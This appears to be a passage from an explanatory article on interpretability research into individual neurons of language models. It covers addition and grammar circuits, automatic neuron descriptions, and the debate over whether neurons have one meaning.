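The neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Llama model 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They scored each neuron by the chance that its contribution was higher on a random sum ending in a given digit than on a random sum ending in a different digit. A score of 0.5 means no relationship, and scores near 0 or 1 mean a strong one. For every digit, they found at least one neuron above 0.9 or below 0.1. As a check,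 they also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no obvious use in decimal addition, and found none.

The neuron that best identified sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, but its automatically generated description was about the word "and" before items in a list. The description for one of the neurons for sums ending in 7 mentioned years such as 2017. This is closer, since 2017 also ends in 7, but a reader wouldn't infer the neuron's role in addition from it. Such descriptions summarise the text that activates a neuron, and this may not reveal what the neuron does in a particular calculation.

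Reading the agreement neurons by hand gave better results. One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another has positive values at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative values on plural forms in languages such as German. Since both its positive and negative values involve plurals, this neuron could be described as having one meaning or two related ones. Automatic descriptions of other neurons in the same circuit mention chemical production and the word "Times", which have no clear link to grammar.

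Researchers now publicly disagree about how similar two responses must be to count as one meaning. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the company where Shilov and colleagues did their research, published a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. It treated each neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers this definition of a single meaning too loose. An earlier project led by Cammarata had judged only about 2% of neurons readable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

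Shilov and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found evidence of sparse computation by neurons in a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and wrote short descriptions that predict when the neurons fire strongly. As with SoLU, predicting strong activations doesn't establish what the weaker ones mean.

### Neurons that take part in several tasks

Some neurons matter on almost every task. Arora and colleagues removed 12 from their circuits by hand because these neurons appeared in every dataset and at many positions. Shilov and colleagues independently identified 17 neurons that were among the most important on more than 20% of passages. Three of the four that they name in the "an" experiment are also on Arora and colleagues' list. These neurons fire almost constantly, but they affect many predictions.

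Neuron 936 in layer 30 is a less extreme example. In Arora and colleagues' addition problems, its positive values counted slightly against the model's output, mainly when the sum ended in 1. When the model had to give the opposites of words in nine languages, the neuron's negative values supported the model's output only in English. The neuron may have two unrelated roles, or one general role that affects both tasks.

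A neuron used in several tasks isn't necessarily polysemantic. Shilov and colleagues describe earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, who found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers. The model also uses these neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. These questions all require addition, so the neurons could have the same function in each.

The community method can't show how often a neuron has unrelated roles, because at each level of detail its clustering algorithm puts every neuron in at most one group, even if the neuron works with several. In the four-neuron example with Korean text and recipes, every neuron belonged to three pairs, so the algorithm could not have recovered all six pairs at once.

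### How far the grammar results extend

The agreement circuits are small partly because the task is narrow. The score compares two forms of one verb, so a circuit can be perfectly faithful even if it makes both forms unlikely. The two openings in a pair differ only in the subject's number, and neurons that respond the same way to both get no credit. The 40 test pairs came from the same templates as the training pairs. Arora and colleagues obtained small circuits without using the paired openings to rank neurons, but the sentences still followed the templates. A circuit specifies the word at which each neuron matters, so it can't be applied unchanged to a sentence with a different structure.

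The "an" community passed a broader test, which used ordinary text and a measure that covers the whole prediction. But removing the community had little effect on some common expressions, such as "to give you an", after which the model could still predict "example".

Grammar may also be unusually well suited to small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify 5,281 communities. Grammar communities made up 2.9% of the total but accounted for 15.3% of the passages that the communities explained. Communities for retrieving facts, copying and calculating made up 3.7% of the total and accounted for 2.9% of those passages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model might dedicate neurons to frequent decisions that need an exact answer, because this protects them from interference. They didn't test this, and they note that their method finds frequent behaviours more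 easily.
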